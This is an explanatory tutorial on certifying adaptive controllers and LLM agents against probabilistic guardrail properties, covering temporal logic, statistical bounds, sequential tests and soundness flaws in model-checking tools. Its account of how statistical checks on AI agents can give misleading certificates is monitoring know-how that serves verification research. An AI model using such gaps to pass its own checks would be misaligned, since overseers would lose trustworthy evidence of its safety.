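# Verifying Adaptive Controllers Against Probabilistic Guardrail Properties

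## What the statement says and what each part of it fixes

An adaptive controller is a decision-making system whose rule for choosing actions changes with experience. Autopilots that re-estimate how a damaged aircraft responds to its rudder belong to this class. So do robots that go on learning after delivery, and agents built on large language models (LLMs) that keep notes or edit their own instructions. Engineers can rarely prove that such a system will never misbehave. What they can sometimes offer is a probabilistic guardrail statement: over a stated distribution of test situations, the controller's runs satisfy a stated property with at least a stated probability. In symbols:

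Pr over ω ∼ D [ trace(C, ω) satisfies φ ] ≥ 1 − α

Very different fields use this form. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) uses it for vehicles, medical devices and industrial controllers, with ε in place of α. For LLM agents, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) replaces the usual software test, f(x) = y, with the assertion that f(x) satisfies φ with probability at least θ.

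To illustrate the symbols, suppose a small wholesaler hands its ordering to a controller. The firm pays suppliers on delivery and collects from customers weeks later, so it can sell well and still run out of money. Each morning the controller reads the cash balance, stock and open orders, then decides what to buy. Its guardrail is that cash stays above zero on each of the 250 trading days in a run. The setup resembles the cash-constrained inventory benchmark that Garrone (2026) used in *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* to test repairs to a rule-based controller, but the wholesaler and its numbers are invented.

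### The parts of the formula

C is the controller, including everything that fixes its behaviour at the start of a run. For the wholesaler, that means the forecasting code, the current parameters, the rule that updates them and the controller's memory. For an LLM agent, Bhardwaj counts the prompt, the tools, the logic that connects the steps, and the language model with its version, temperature and sampling settings. Changing any of these produces a different C, and the old probability applies only to the old C. His motivating scenario is a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the provider has updated the language model without telling anyone.

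The symbol ω stands for what the controller does not choose: opening stock, each day's demand, late deliveries, and the seeds of the random number generators. Together, C and ω determine the run. D is the evaluation distribution, from which testers draw ω. A description of D must be specific enough to draw test runs from, such as "weekly demand resampled from five years of sales records" rather than "realistic conditions."

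The trace is the full record of one run, but papers differ on what it includes. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, defines it as an alternating sequence of states and actions, where the states include the conversation history and the agent's working memory. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) adds the final decision and the reply to the user. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) includes only tool calls. The choice matters because φ can only concern what the trace contains. For example, nobody can tell from a log of closing balances whether the wholesaler's account went below zero at noon.

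The guardrail property φ is a condition that each trace either satisfies or violates. It can allow more than one correct course of action. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, for example, a contract defines a class of acceptable outcomes, which may include a qualified refusal or a handover to a person, and each trajectory still either passes or fails.

Many properties come with an assumption about the environment. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* follows the standard definition of an assume-guarantee contract, under which a run also counts as compliant whenever the environment breaks the assumption. Suppose the wholesaler's contract assumes that every supplier delivers within ten days. If this holds all year in only one run in ten, and the controller runs out of cash in half of those runs, the contract is satisfied in 95% of runs. Bhardwaj instead conditions on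 the preconditions, counting only the runs in which suppliers deliver on time, and the controller meets its guarantee in 50% of those. Both numbers are correct, so readers need to know which one is reported.

The last part, α, is the tolerated failure probability. With α = 0.01, the wholesaler accepts insolvency in at most one year in a hundred, as long as the years resemble draws from D. Whoever bears the loss should choose α, because it can't be derived mathematically.

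### Properties that unfold over time

Temporal logic has a few operators for writing φ. "Always" requires a condition to be true at every moment, "eventually" requires it at some moment, and "until" requires one condition to stay true up to the moment another becomes true. Each operator can have time bounds. The wholesaler's guardrail is "always, from day 1 to day 250, cash > 0." A rule using "until" might be that the controller places no order above $20,000 until the manager has approved one. Operators can also be combined. For example, a formula in *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) requires, roughly, that a signal stay above 8 throughout time steps 1 to 3 and drop below 10 at least once in the same interval.

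Nesting the operators gives rules about recovery, such as "always, if cash falls below $10,000, then it returns to that level within five days". Bhardwaj insists on the deadline, arguing that a promise to recover at some unspecified time is in practice the same as no promise. The deadline matters even more on a finite trace, where "eventually" without one just means "before the recording stops".

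Signal temporal logic applies these operators to real-valued signals, and it comes with a robustness score that measures by how much a trace passes or fails. The score follows simple rules:

- For "cash > 0" on a given day, the score is the cash balance itself.
- "Always" takes the minimum over the days it covers, and "eventually" takes the maximum.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.
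- "Until" looks for the best moment to switch. It scores each candidate moment by the smaller of two values, the second condition's score at that moment and the first condition's worst score up to then, and keeps the largest result.

A trace satisfies φ if its robustness score is positive and violates φ if the score is negative. A year in which the wholesaler's lowest balance is $40,000 scores 40,000, and a year in which it is $12 scores 12. Both years satisfy φ, but the difference matters to anyone running the business. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* therefore addresses both whether the property holds with probability above 1 − ε and whether the robustness score lies in a given interval with that probability.

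The score depends only on the worst moment, not on how long it lasted, so one day at −$300 and sixty days at −$300 get the same score. When φ joins conditions in different units, such as dollars of cash and days of stock, taking the minimum means comparing quantities that have no common scale until somebody chooses one.

### How often the controller fails, how often the test misleads

Testers can only infer the failure probability from a finite number of runs, and even a thousand runs without a failure may be luck. A second number, the error probability δ, is the largest probability, over the random choice of test runs, that the procedure certifies a controller whose failure probability exceeds α. The confidence is 1 − δ.

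α describes the controller and δ describes the test. Suppose α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If a hundred teams each tested a controller that goes broke more often than one year in a hundred, we should expect at most about five of them to receive a certificate. More test runs don't make the controller safer, but they allow a smaller δ, or a smaller α at the same δ (the arithmetic is covered with the sampling view).

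Papers use these letters differently. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of statistical guarantees for autonomous systems, uses δ for the failure probability. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) keeps δ for the error of the test and uses α for the Rényi divergences, a family of distances between distributions.

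| Work | Tolerated failure probability | Chance that the test misleads | Other uses of α and δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilji and colleagues | 1 − q | δ | α: order of a Rényi divergence |
| Lindemann and colleagues | δ | no separate letter in the basic form | none |
| Bhardwaj, *AgentAssay* | 1 − θ | α for false alarms, β for missed regressions | δ: size of the drop to detect |
| Bhardwaj, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* | 1 − p | not part of the definition | δ: tolerated deviation; α: natural rate of drift |

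A reader who mistakes "δ = 0.05" in the survey for 95% confidence that the system is safe has accepted a system that may fail in one run out of twenty.

### Three ways to adapt

The formula contains a single controller, C, but an adaptive controller changes. Whether that is a problem depends on when the change happens and what it preserves.

The first case is a controller that learns during a run and starts every run from the same point. The wholesaler's controller might begin each simulated year with the same demand forecast and update it daily. The statement is then about the whole learner, meaning its code, starting parameters and update rule. This learner counts as a frozen controller even though its decisions on day 200 follow a different forecast from those on day 1. Runs with independently drawn ω are independent because the reset erases whatever the controller learned. The guardrail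 must also hold during the first weeks, when the controller still performs poorly. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) explicitly requires this of its drones, whose contract must hold throughout learning as well as in a static configuration. If the firm installs the forecast from day 250 as the new starting point, it creates a different controller, which has not been tested.

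Memory that carries over from run to run is harder to handle. If the controller keeps notes on suppliers from one year to the next, the second year starts with the notes from the first, so successive runs are neither independent nor identically distributed. Suppose that one first year in twenty leaves behind a bad note, and that the controller becomes insolvent in half of all later years with the note and in none without it. A tester who simulates a single history of a thousand years samples only once whether the first year leaves a bad note, and so has a 0.95 probability of seeing no failures. Yet across histories, the chance of insolvency in a given later year is 2.5%.

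Testers can recover a well-defined statement in two ways. They can copy the memory as it stands and restore that copy before each test run, but the statement then covers only the next run. Or they can treat a whole sequence of years as one long run and sample many sequences, which takes far more testing. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating bounds from traces that are not independent as one of the open problems for LLM agents.

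Revision between runs is a lasting change to the controller, whether developers make it or the controller rewrites its own rules. The wholesaler's controller, for example, may replace its reorder rule every December. Revisions produce a series of controllers, C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on, and each needs a separate statement. Runs of one revision are independent if each starts from the same state, but the seeds that exposed the fault are no longer a fair test, because the developers chose the repair to pass them. Garrone therefore uses held-out seeds or cloned initial states for the retest. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a certificate as limited to the task distribution, model versions and arrangement of agents under which the testers obtained it, so it does not apply after a model upgrade.

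In one week of ordinary use, an LLM agent can pick up a user's preferences during a conversation, save some of them to a file, and have its underlying model replaced.

### Steps, windows and runs

A failure probability means little without the period it covers. Suppose the wholesaler, if still solvent, has a 0.0001 chance of running out of cash on any trading day. The chance is about 0.2% over a month of 21 trading days and 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰, or about 2.5%, over the 250-day run. To keep the chance over the whole run to 1%, the daily chance must fall to roughly 0.00004.

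The conversion relies on the phrase "given that it is still solvent". If 0.0001 is instead the share of all runs in which cash is at or below zero on a given day, the yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.01%, if the same runs are insolvent on all 250 days, to 2.5%, if no run is insolvent on more than one day. A per-step probability therefore gives only a range for the whole run unless the dependence between steps is also known. The cautious choice is the top of that range, which is the daily figure multiplied by 250.

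In a starker example from Bhardwaj, an agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, gets through 100 steps without a violation only 36.6% of the time. He then adds a recovery mechanism that repairs 95% of violations, computes a bound of 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95, and presents the change as a move from 36.6% to a 95% guarantee. But the first figure is the probability of no violation, and the second is a lower bound on the probability of no unrepaired violation, so the agent still violates something in 63% of sessions. Recovery adds nothing for a wholesaler whose bank closes the account at the first overdraft. Bhardwaj also gives a lemma that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear form comes from the inequality used in the proof. If repairs succeed independently, the probability of no unrepaired violation is 0.9995 to the power of the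 number of steps, which still decays exponentially, only more slowly.

His central definition, (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, keeps these matters apart better than the example does. A contract has hard constraints, which tolerate no violation, and soft ones, which the agent may break for a while. Over a session of T steps, and given that the preconditions hold at the start, the agent must meet two demands:

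- With probability at least p, all hard constraints hold at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of satisfied soft constraints drops below 1 − δ, it is back at 1 − δ or more within k steps.

Both demands apply to individual sessions. The k-step window is part of φ, and the probability is taken over whole sessions, so p corresponds to 1 − α. Because the two demands may fail in different sessions, the probability that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 2p − 1, which is 0.98 for p = 0.99. With four soft constraints and a tolerance of δ = 0.25, the agent may leave one constraint broken for the entire session, because the share of satisfied constraints never drops below 0.75 and the recovery window therefore never starts.

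Even specialists misread the triple. Bensalem and colleagues describe it as a contract that holds with probability p and confidence 1 − δ over windows of k steps. This treats the tolerance δ as a sampling error and applies the statement to each window instead of each run. Bhardwaj and colleagues correct a different error, the claim that soft compliance never deviates by more than δ at any step. That condition is stricter than the original and leaves no room for recovery.

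A per-window statement would be that the wholesaler stays solvent in any given month with probability 0.998. This form suits a controller that runs without a natural end, but readers have to multiply the monthly probabilities to get a figure for the year. For a run of definite length, the per-run form is the safest to publish because readers don't have to assume anything about how the windows depend on each other.

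### One published statement, taken apart

Khilji and colleagues published an evaluation in September 2026 that shows how much a single probability can depend on the exact conditions under which it is defined. They mainly study how to certify classifiers under random noise, but an extension covers SafetyPointGoal2, a simulated navigation task in which a robot heads for goal positions and incurs a cost when it enters hazards. They trained three controllers for 10 million steps each and then froze them. During a run, the program adds Gaussian noise to the controller's chosen action, a fixed rule accepts or rejects the result, and a fallback action is available if nothing passes. One variant draws a single noisy proposal per step and the other draws four, giving six combinations of controller and variant.

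All six certify an event probability above 0.5, with an error probability of at most 0.001 for the six together. So δ = 0.001 is strict, but α = 0.5 is loose, since it would let the robot incur a cost in half of its runs. The measured behaviour was better, with between 45 and 69 of 256 runs (18% to 27%) incurring a cost. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent outcomes can stray from its expectation, takes 0.13 off each success rate and leaves lower bounds from 0.600 to 0.694. The certificate also covers small deliberate shifts of the action proposals, up to a cumulative budget of 0.02 per run. Under the worst such shift, the bounds fall to between 0.560 and 0.657.

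The event φ is that the robot incurs no cost until it reaches its first goal or has executed 500 steps. This is a temporal "until" property with a time limit, so a robot that never reaches a goal still passes if it incurs no cost for 500 steps. Across the six combinations, 1,209 runs passed, and 714 of them (59%) did so by reaching the step limit. For the third controller, slightly more runs passed by reaching a goal than by timing out. The event does not cover what happens after the first goal.

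The distribution D is uniform over 256 fixed reset seeds, with one noisy run per seed. The only randomness in the experiment is the noise within each run, and the guarantee applies to the average over those 256 starting layouts. A layout on which the robot always fails would affect the result only by lowering that average by 0.4 percentage points. Khilji and colleagues state that the result does not extend to other reset distributions.

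An earlier study by the same group used the event "reaches the goal before any cost" and did not certify a probability of 0.5. A pilot on 16 seeds informed the new event. The group fixed the 256 evaluation seeds in advance and kept them separate from the earlier confirmation seeds and the 36 development seeds. This is statistically sound because the group settled the event before drawing the runs that count and left the earlier outcomes out of the calculation. But the new event changed what the number means. By the old criterion, with the 500-step limit, the best of the six combinations would have had 107 successes in 256, or 42%, which is below one half even before allowing for sampling error. "Certified above 0.5" became true when staying safe began to count as success. The group deserves credit for disclosing this, and few readers could have reconstructed it, because the stored results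 contain only a summary of each run and no step-by-step traces.

People disagree about what would justify asserting such an inequality for a controller that adapts. One view is that sampled runs of a fixed controller are enough. A second is that the probability should be computed from a model of the controller and its surroundings. A third is that it is better to bound the controller while it runs and, as *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) does, estimate how likely the current run is to violate its specification given what has happened so far. A fourth is that every revision needs its own test. These views differ on how small an α anyone can establish, whether D can represent deployment, and what a probability over whole traces leaves out. The question about D arises because, according to *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution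 Shift* (2023), such guarantees no longer hold once the deployed system's trajectories follow a different distribution.

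## The view that sampled runs of a fixed controller are enough

If the controller is frozen, D stays fixed, and testers draw every ω independently, then the test runs are independent and each violates φ with the same unknown probability p. The wholesaler's controller may revise its demand forecast 250 times within a simulated year, but the tester records one outcome per year, solvent or insolvent, and can learn about p by counting the insolvent years.

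The strongest argument for this view is that counting failures works however complicated the controller is. The tester doesn't need to know the neural network's weights or the environment's equations, or be able to analyse the update rule. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) treats a robot simulator as a random number generator that returns one score per rollout, or simulated run. The paper's bound on the failure probability depends only on the number of rollouts, the number of failures and the chosen error probability. It applies equally to a controller trained by reinforcement learning and to a plan written by a language model.

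Statistical model checking estimates probabilities by simulating a formal model many times, and it needs a constant amount of memory. The main alternative, exploring every state the model can reach, becomes unmanageable as the model grows. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that statistical model checking easily beats exhaustive tools in competitions that accept statistical answers.

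### The zero-failure rule

The simplest test asks for n runs without a single failure. If p is larger than α, the probability that all n runs pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than (1 − α)ⁿ. The test therefore keeps its promise if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − α) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At δ = 0.05, this means 59 clean runs for α = 0.05, 299 for α = 0.01 and 2,995 for α = 0.001. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − α) is close to −α, the number of runs required is roughly 3/α. The wholesaler needs 299 simulated years without an insolvency. A tolerance of one in a million would require about three million runs, so very small values of α need separate treatment.

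The 95% is not the probability that this particular controller is safe. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution over p, as in Bayesian methods.

The rule also often rejects good controllers. A controller that goes broke in one year out of 500, a fifth of the rate the wholesaler allows, has only a 55% chance of getting through 299 years without a failure.

### When some runs fail

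If the controller goes broke in one of the 299 years, the wholesaler can use the exact binomial bound, published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934. The bound is the largest value of p at which k or fewer failures in n runs have probability at least δ. With k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure rule. With one failure in 299 runs it is 1.58%, which is above α = 0.01, so the wholesaler gets no certificate. According to Vincent and colleagues, who derive the same one-sided bound for robots, no method can improve on it without adding artificial randomness to the verdict.

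A tester who wants to allow for a few failures has to plan more runs. At δ = 0.05 the bound requires the following:

| Failures allowed | Runs for α = 0.05 | Runs for α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

The observed failure rate has to be well below α. Four failures in 913 runs is a rate of 0.44%, which is only just low enough to certify α = 1%.

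Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula but requires more runs. Estimating p to within ±ε takes n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs, which is 18,445 for ±0.01 at 95% confidence. Budde and colleagues give a figure of 9,701 for the Clopper-Pearson method in the worst case, when p is near one half. The gap is much wider for rare failures. If no run fails, certifying α = 0.01 with Hoeffding's inequality takes 14,979 runs, fifty times the 299 of the exact rule, because the inequality does not account for how little the outcomes vary when p is close to zero.

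In return, it is more general, since the runs must be independent but don't have to share the same p. That suits the navigation study by Khilji and colleagues, in which every run had its own layout. The one-sided formula gives their deduction of 0.13 for 256 runs when δ = 0.001 is split six ways.

### Stopping early

Each row of the table is valid if the team chose it in advance. But suppose a team plans 299 runs, sees a failure at run 120, and decides to continue to 473 with one failure allowed, then moves on to 628 after a second failure. Moving down the rows in this way gives a bad controller several chances to pass. If the controller fails in barely more than 1% of years, the probability that it has received a certificate is 5.0% by run 299, 7.6% by run 473, 9.3% by run 628 and 10.7% by run 773, yet the team still reports δ = 0.05.

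Checking the bound after every run gives the same figures, because for a given number of failures the bound first drops to 1% at the run count in the table. Budde and colleagues point out that, in general, a valid interval becomes invalid if it is recomputed after each run and the test stops once it is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the same data as the estimate, so stopping this way can bias the result. One remedy they describe is to allocate part of δ to a rough estimate of p, then use that estimate to fix the number of runs for the rest of the test.

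Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the tester decide after every run whether to stop. The tester picks two failure probabilities, say 0.2% for a good controller and 1% for an unacceptable one, and tracks the likelihood of the results under the first divided by their likelihood under the second. The ratio starts at 1. A passed run multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and a failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or one fifth. The tester certifies the controller when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/20.

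The test keeps δ at 0.05 because, if p is 1%, the ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair bets has at most a one in twenty chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. If p is above 1%, the game is worse than fair, so the chance is no higher.

For the wholesaler, certification takes 373 runs if none fails, and each failure adds about 200. That is more than 299 runs, but a single failure no longer ends the test. A controller with p = 0.2% passes at least 95% of the time, after about 600 runs on average. A fixed-size test with the same two error rates needs 913 runs. A controller with p between 0.2% and 1% could pass or fail, which does no harm here because all of those values are within the wholesaler's tolerance.

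Wald's test only decides between two probabilities chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence gives an interval for p after every run, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain p. To construct it, the tester applies a similar test to every possible value of p at once. For each candidate value, the tester calculates the probability of the results so far, then divides a weighted average of the probabilities under other values by it. The tester discards the candidate once this ratio reaches 1/δ. For the true value, the ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1, so the chance that the tester ever discards it is at most δ. The team can therefore stop whenever it likes, whether because the money has run out or because the result looks good.

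The number of clean runs needed depends on how the rival failure probabilities are weighted. If all values from 0 to 1 are weighted equally, ruling out failure probabilities of 1% or more takes 984 clean runs. Putting all the weight on p = 0 gives the 299-run rule again, under which a single failure bankrupts the gambler. A team that expects p to be small but not zero would weight small values heavily and need between 299 and 984 clean runs.

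### Several properties at once

The wholesaler may have five guardrails, covering cash, stock, order size, supplier limits and approvals, and score all five on the same runs. If each certificate has δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of properties. With δ = 0.01 for each, the zero-failure rule requires 459 runs instead of 299, and twenty properties would require 597. The number of runs grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of δ.

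Vincent and colleagues introduce such corrections for choosing the best of several candidate controllers, but the same arithmetic applies to testing several properties. If the m tests use separate, independent runs, the Šidák correction, which allows each test an error probability of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m), needs slightly fewer runs than Bonferroni. The wholesaler needs Bonferroni because its five properties are scored on the same traces, so the tests are not independent.

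The firm needs no correction if it will issue either all five certificates or none. It can then issue them wrongly only if some property fails too often and still passes its own test, which has a probability of at most 5%. A better option is to combine the five into one property that a run satisfies only if it satisfies them all. The same 299 clean runs then certify that all five hold together in 99% of years, while five separate certificates at 99% guarantee this for only 95% of years.

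### Tools that miss more often than they claim

All of this is settled statistics, but much of the software does something else. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of. They call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. For probabilities, the defaults were:

| Tool | Number of runs fixed in advance | Runs continue until the interval is narrow enough |
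|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Hoeffding (sound) | not offered |
| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | normal interval, rechecked |
| FIG | Wilson | Student's t, rechecked |
| HYPEG | not offered | Student's t, rechecked |
| MODES, earlier version | Hoeffding (sound) | Chen |
| MultiVeStA | not offered | normal interval, rechecked |
| Plasma Lab | Hoeffding (sound) | Hoeffding (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's t | Student's t, rechecked |
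| SBIP | normal interval | Hoeffding (sound) |
| SMC Storm | not offered | Chen |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Clopper-Pearson, rechecked |

"Rechecked" means that the tool recomputes the interval after each run and stops when it is narrow enough, which is the peeking error. Chen's method worked well in experiments but lacks a complete proof. Five of the eight tools that offer a mode with a fixed number of runs use a sound method for it. Only two of the ten tools with an open-ended mode do so there, and both rely on the Hoeffding formula, which needs many runs.

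The normal interval, the textbook estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, works badly for rare events. If a controller fails with probability p = 2%, then 36% of 50-run tests will have no failures. In those tests the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses p. These misses alone keep the interval's real coverage below 64%, whatever confidence level the tester chose.

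Budde and colleagues tested whether unsound methods cause errors on realistic models by running them on 44 benchmark problems at a nominal confidence of 95%, repeating each analysis 5,000 times. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, fell below 95% for the normal interval on 31 problems, 10 of them by a statistically significant margin, and was 90.8% at worst. Student's t fell short on 32 problems, with a worst case of 90.2%. Rechecking the normal interval after every run fell short on only 24, but its worst case was 72.3%. Hoeffding's inequality never fell short, but in the open-ended mode it exceeded the ten-minute limit on 39 of the 44 problems.

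These rates are for the methods as implemented in MODES, the group's own tool, and for expected rewards (average totals such as a cost per run). They are not measured error rates of PRISM or UPPAAL SMC on a guardrail probability, but they show that a tool's "95%" is worth checking before it goes in a certificate. MODES has used Clopper-Pearson for probabilities by default since version 3.1.281.

### Robots in simulation

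Vincent and colleagues checked their bounds on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For a two-legged runner, a four-legged "ant" and a swimmer, they optimised a sequence of motor commands and estimated its true performance from 10,000 rollouts with random starting states. They then computed each bound 1,000 times with δ = 0.2, using a fresh batch of 100 rollouts each time. Every type of bound held in at least 80% of the batches, consistent with the theory.

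A second experiment tested the certificate. The ant had to keep its torso at a height between 0.5 and 1 units throughout the rollout with probability at least 0.7. With ten rollouts and δ = 0.2, the exact bound accepts a controller if at most one rollout fails. A controller that fails exactly 30% of the time would pass with probability 0.149, which is below the permitted 0.2 because failures come in whole numbers. The group ran the test 1,000 times on each of 20 random command sequences, and the acceptance rates closely matched the binomial prediction.

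These command sequences did not depend on anything the robot sensed, and they involved no learning. The experiments therefore confirm the statistics but show nothing specific about adaptive controllers. A defender of the view would reply that adaptive controllers are no different here, since a learning controller that is reset before each run also produces independent passes and failures.

Vincent and colleagues bound the cost of a run as well as its probability of failure. The value at risk is the cost that a stated share of runs does not exceed, and the simplest bound on it is the worst cost in the sample. This bound needs the same number of runs as the zero-failure rule. After 299 simulated years, the wholesaler can say with 95% confidence that in 99% of years the lowest cash balance will be no lower than the lowest in the sample. Bounds on the average cost also require a known maximum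 cost per run, because a finite sample can miss an enormous loss if it is rare enough.

Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) work through a small example with a learned controller in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*. A mobile robot must reach a goal and, when a collision threatens, evade a moving obstacle by turning in a prescribed direction. They started from a hand-built safe controller and looked for the range of random disturbances it could tolerate. They then trained a reinforcement-learning agent that could change the safe controller's commands only within that range. They tested the trained agent separately, because a learned policy does not choose its disturbances at random.

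The trained agent satisfied the specification in all 50 runs of each test. This gives 92.3% confidence (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that the probability of safe behaviour is at least 95%. Nine more successful runs per test would have raised the confidence to 95%.

The search for the range of disturbances repeated the 50-run test on wider and wider ranges until one failed. This repetition doesn't invalidate the result, because the search can return a range that is too wide only if the first such range passes its own fresh test, which has a probability of at most 7.7%.

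### Scenario theory for self-adaptive software

Software engineers face the same problem with programs that reconfigure themselves while running. *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* (Mandrioli and Maggio, 2021) applies scenario theory, a method from robust control. Scenario theory handles optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints by sampling a finite number of them and bounding the probability that the solution would violate a new one. In testing, each run is a constraint, and the solution is the best performance level that every run has met. With a single number to choose, the theory reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ = β, where ε corresponds to α and β to δ.

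This is the zero-failure rule, except that the tester sets the threshold after seeing the results, at the worst value observed. The formula still holds because the bound can be too optimistic only if all n runs avoided the worst fraction ε of outcomes, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Mandrioli and Maggio's first case is a simulated service that monitors chronically ill patients and passes requests to outside providers, some of which fail. The adaptation layer gives each provider a weight, starting at 1, and sends more requests to providers with higher weights. It raises the weight by 50 after a success and lowers it by 50 after a failure. They ran 500 tests, randomising the number and type of requests and the availability and reliability of the providers. The worst result was an average of 2.081 attempts per request. They conclude, with confidence 0.99996, that 98% of runs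 will do no worse. At the more usual confidence of 95%, the same data would support a figure of 99.4%.

That worst value appeared at test 226. The worst value in the first 225 tests was 1.848, so a team that had planned only 225 tests would have certified, at 95% confidence, that at least 98.7% of runs stay at or below 1.848. The next run would have exceeded that bound, which is consistent with the certified statement because it allows up to 1.3% of runs to be worse.

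The paper compares scenario theory with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the largest results and extrapolates. For the probability of needing more than 1.9 attempts, the curve gave 0.92%, 0.73%, 0.58% or 0.37%, depending on whether it was fitted to the top 100, 75, 50 or 25 results, and the theory has no rule for choosing how many to use. Scenario theory avoids this choice but provides no information about values beyond the worst one observed.

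The second case used real software, a video encoder that adjusts its settings frame by frame to reach a target file size without losing too much quality. The encoder processed 160 sports videos from YouTube under each of four adaptation strategies. For 160 runs, the formula gives 97% with confidence 0.992. The paper also gives 99% with β = 0.04, which must be a mistake, because 0.99¹⁶⁰ is 0.20. The best strategy overall was a simple learning algorithm, with a worst quality error of 0.178 and a worst size error of 35,191 bytes.

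Mandrioli and Maggio state the 97% for the two errors together, but their formula is for a single error. Under scenario theory, choosing two thresholds adds a second term to the formula, which lowers the confidence that at least 97% of videos stay within both thresholds to about 95.4%.

### Mapping failures instead of averaging over them

A single failure probability doesn't show where the failures occur. Older work on adaptive control started from that problem. In *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) study deterministic systems in which a few unknown parameters, such as an aircraft's inertia or initial pitch, determine whether a run satisfies φ. They try to map the parameter values for which φ is satisfied.

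The method fits a Gaussian process to the robustness scores of the runs simulated so far. This statistical model predicts the score at untried parameter values and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then simulates mainly at parameter values where the sign of the score is most uncertain, typically along the border between success and failure.

Two of the three examples verify a model reference adaptive controller, a type developed largely for flight control. It estimates unknown parameters while running and corrects its commands so that the system follows a well-behaved reference model. Theory ensures that the tracking error eventually vanishes, but gives little information about how large the error becomes before then. In the first example, φ required one component of the error to stay within 1 for 40 seconds. Two unknown parameters gave a grid of 40,401 combinations,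 and the budget was 350 simulations. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the method misclassified 24% fewer combinations than its closest competitor. The second example added an unknown starting state and three timed requirements. With 1,050 simulations for 214,221 combinations, the improvement was at least 33%.

The third example was an aircraft's heading autopilot, not presented as adaptive, which had to hold altitude to within 35 feet. After 500 simulations, the map was wrong for less than 3% of 937,692 combinations. That is a good result for so few runs, but it could still mean about 28,000 errors.

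An engineer with such a map can restrict the aircraft to the safe region or repair the controller where it fails. If estimates of D change, the engineer can reweight the map without new simulations. But the sampled points are deliberately clustered around the border rather than drawn from D, so their pass rate does not estimate p, and none of the bounds above apply. The map's reliability also depends on how well the Gaussian process describes the system. When the group left the model's settings at their initial values, more data sometimes made the predictions worse. Standard Gaussian processes also work poorly with many unknown parameters, whereas the 299-run rule does not depend on the number of parameters.

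### What has to be true

The coin-flip argument makes four assumptions, one of which, independence, is easier to violate than it looks. Suppose the wholesaler's tester produces 300 runs by combining 30 demand histories with ten sets of delivery times, and demand alone determines which runs end in bankruptcy. The test then contains only 30 independent outcomes, and a result with no bankruptcies certifies α = 0.095, not 0.01. Mandrioli and Maggio warn that tests on a live system may also be dependent, and suggest leaving a delay between them.

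D must stay the same during the test and match the certificate's claim. In the video study, leaving out the 1080p recordings would have lowered the learning strategy's worst size error from about 35,000 bytes to 25,000, and no formula would have revealed the omission. Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator reproduces reality exactly, but concede that this is never quite true.

The controller has to stay fixed for the whole test. The testers may not be able to guarantee this for an agent that calls a language model over the internet, since the provider can replace the model during the 299 runs. A controller chosen from several revisions because it scored best on these runs needs a further correction or a new test.

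Finally, each run must be correctly labelled as a pass or fail. If the script that checks the wholesaler's accounts misses one insolvency in five, 299 clean reports bound the rate of detectable insolvencies at 1% of years, but the rate of all insolvencies at 1.25%.

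## The view that the probability should be computed from a model

A test of 299 simulated years without a failure can still mislead with a probability of up to 5%, and its result is an average over D. If engineers can write down how the controller and its surroundings move from one state to the next, they can calculate the failure probability instead of estimating it, which removes sampling error. The calculation covers every starting state and can assume that the controller always takes the worst permitted action. This suits adaptive controllers, because nobody has to predict what the controller will learn as long as it stays within the permitted actions. Engineers can also repeat the calculation before each run with the latest information about the environment.

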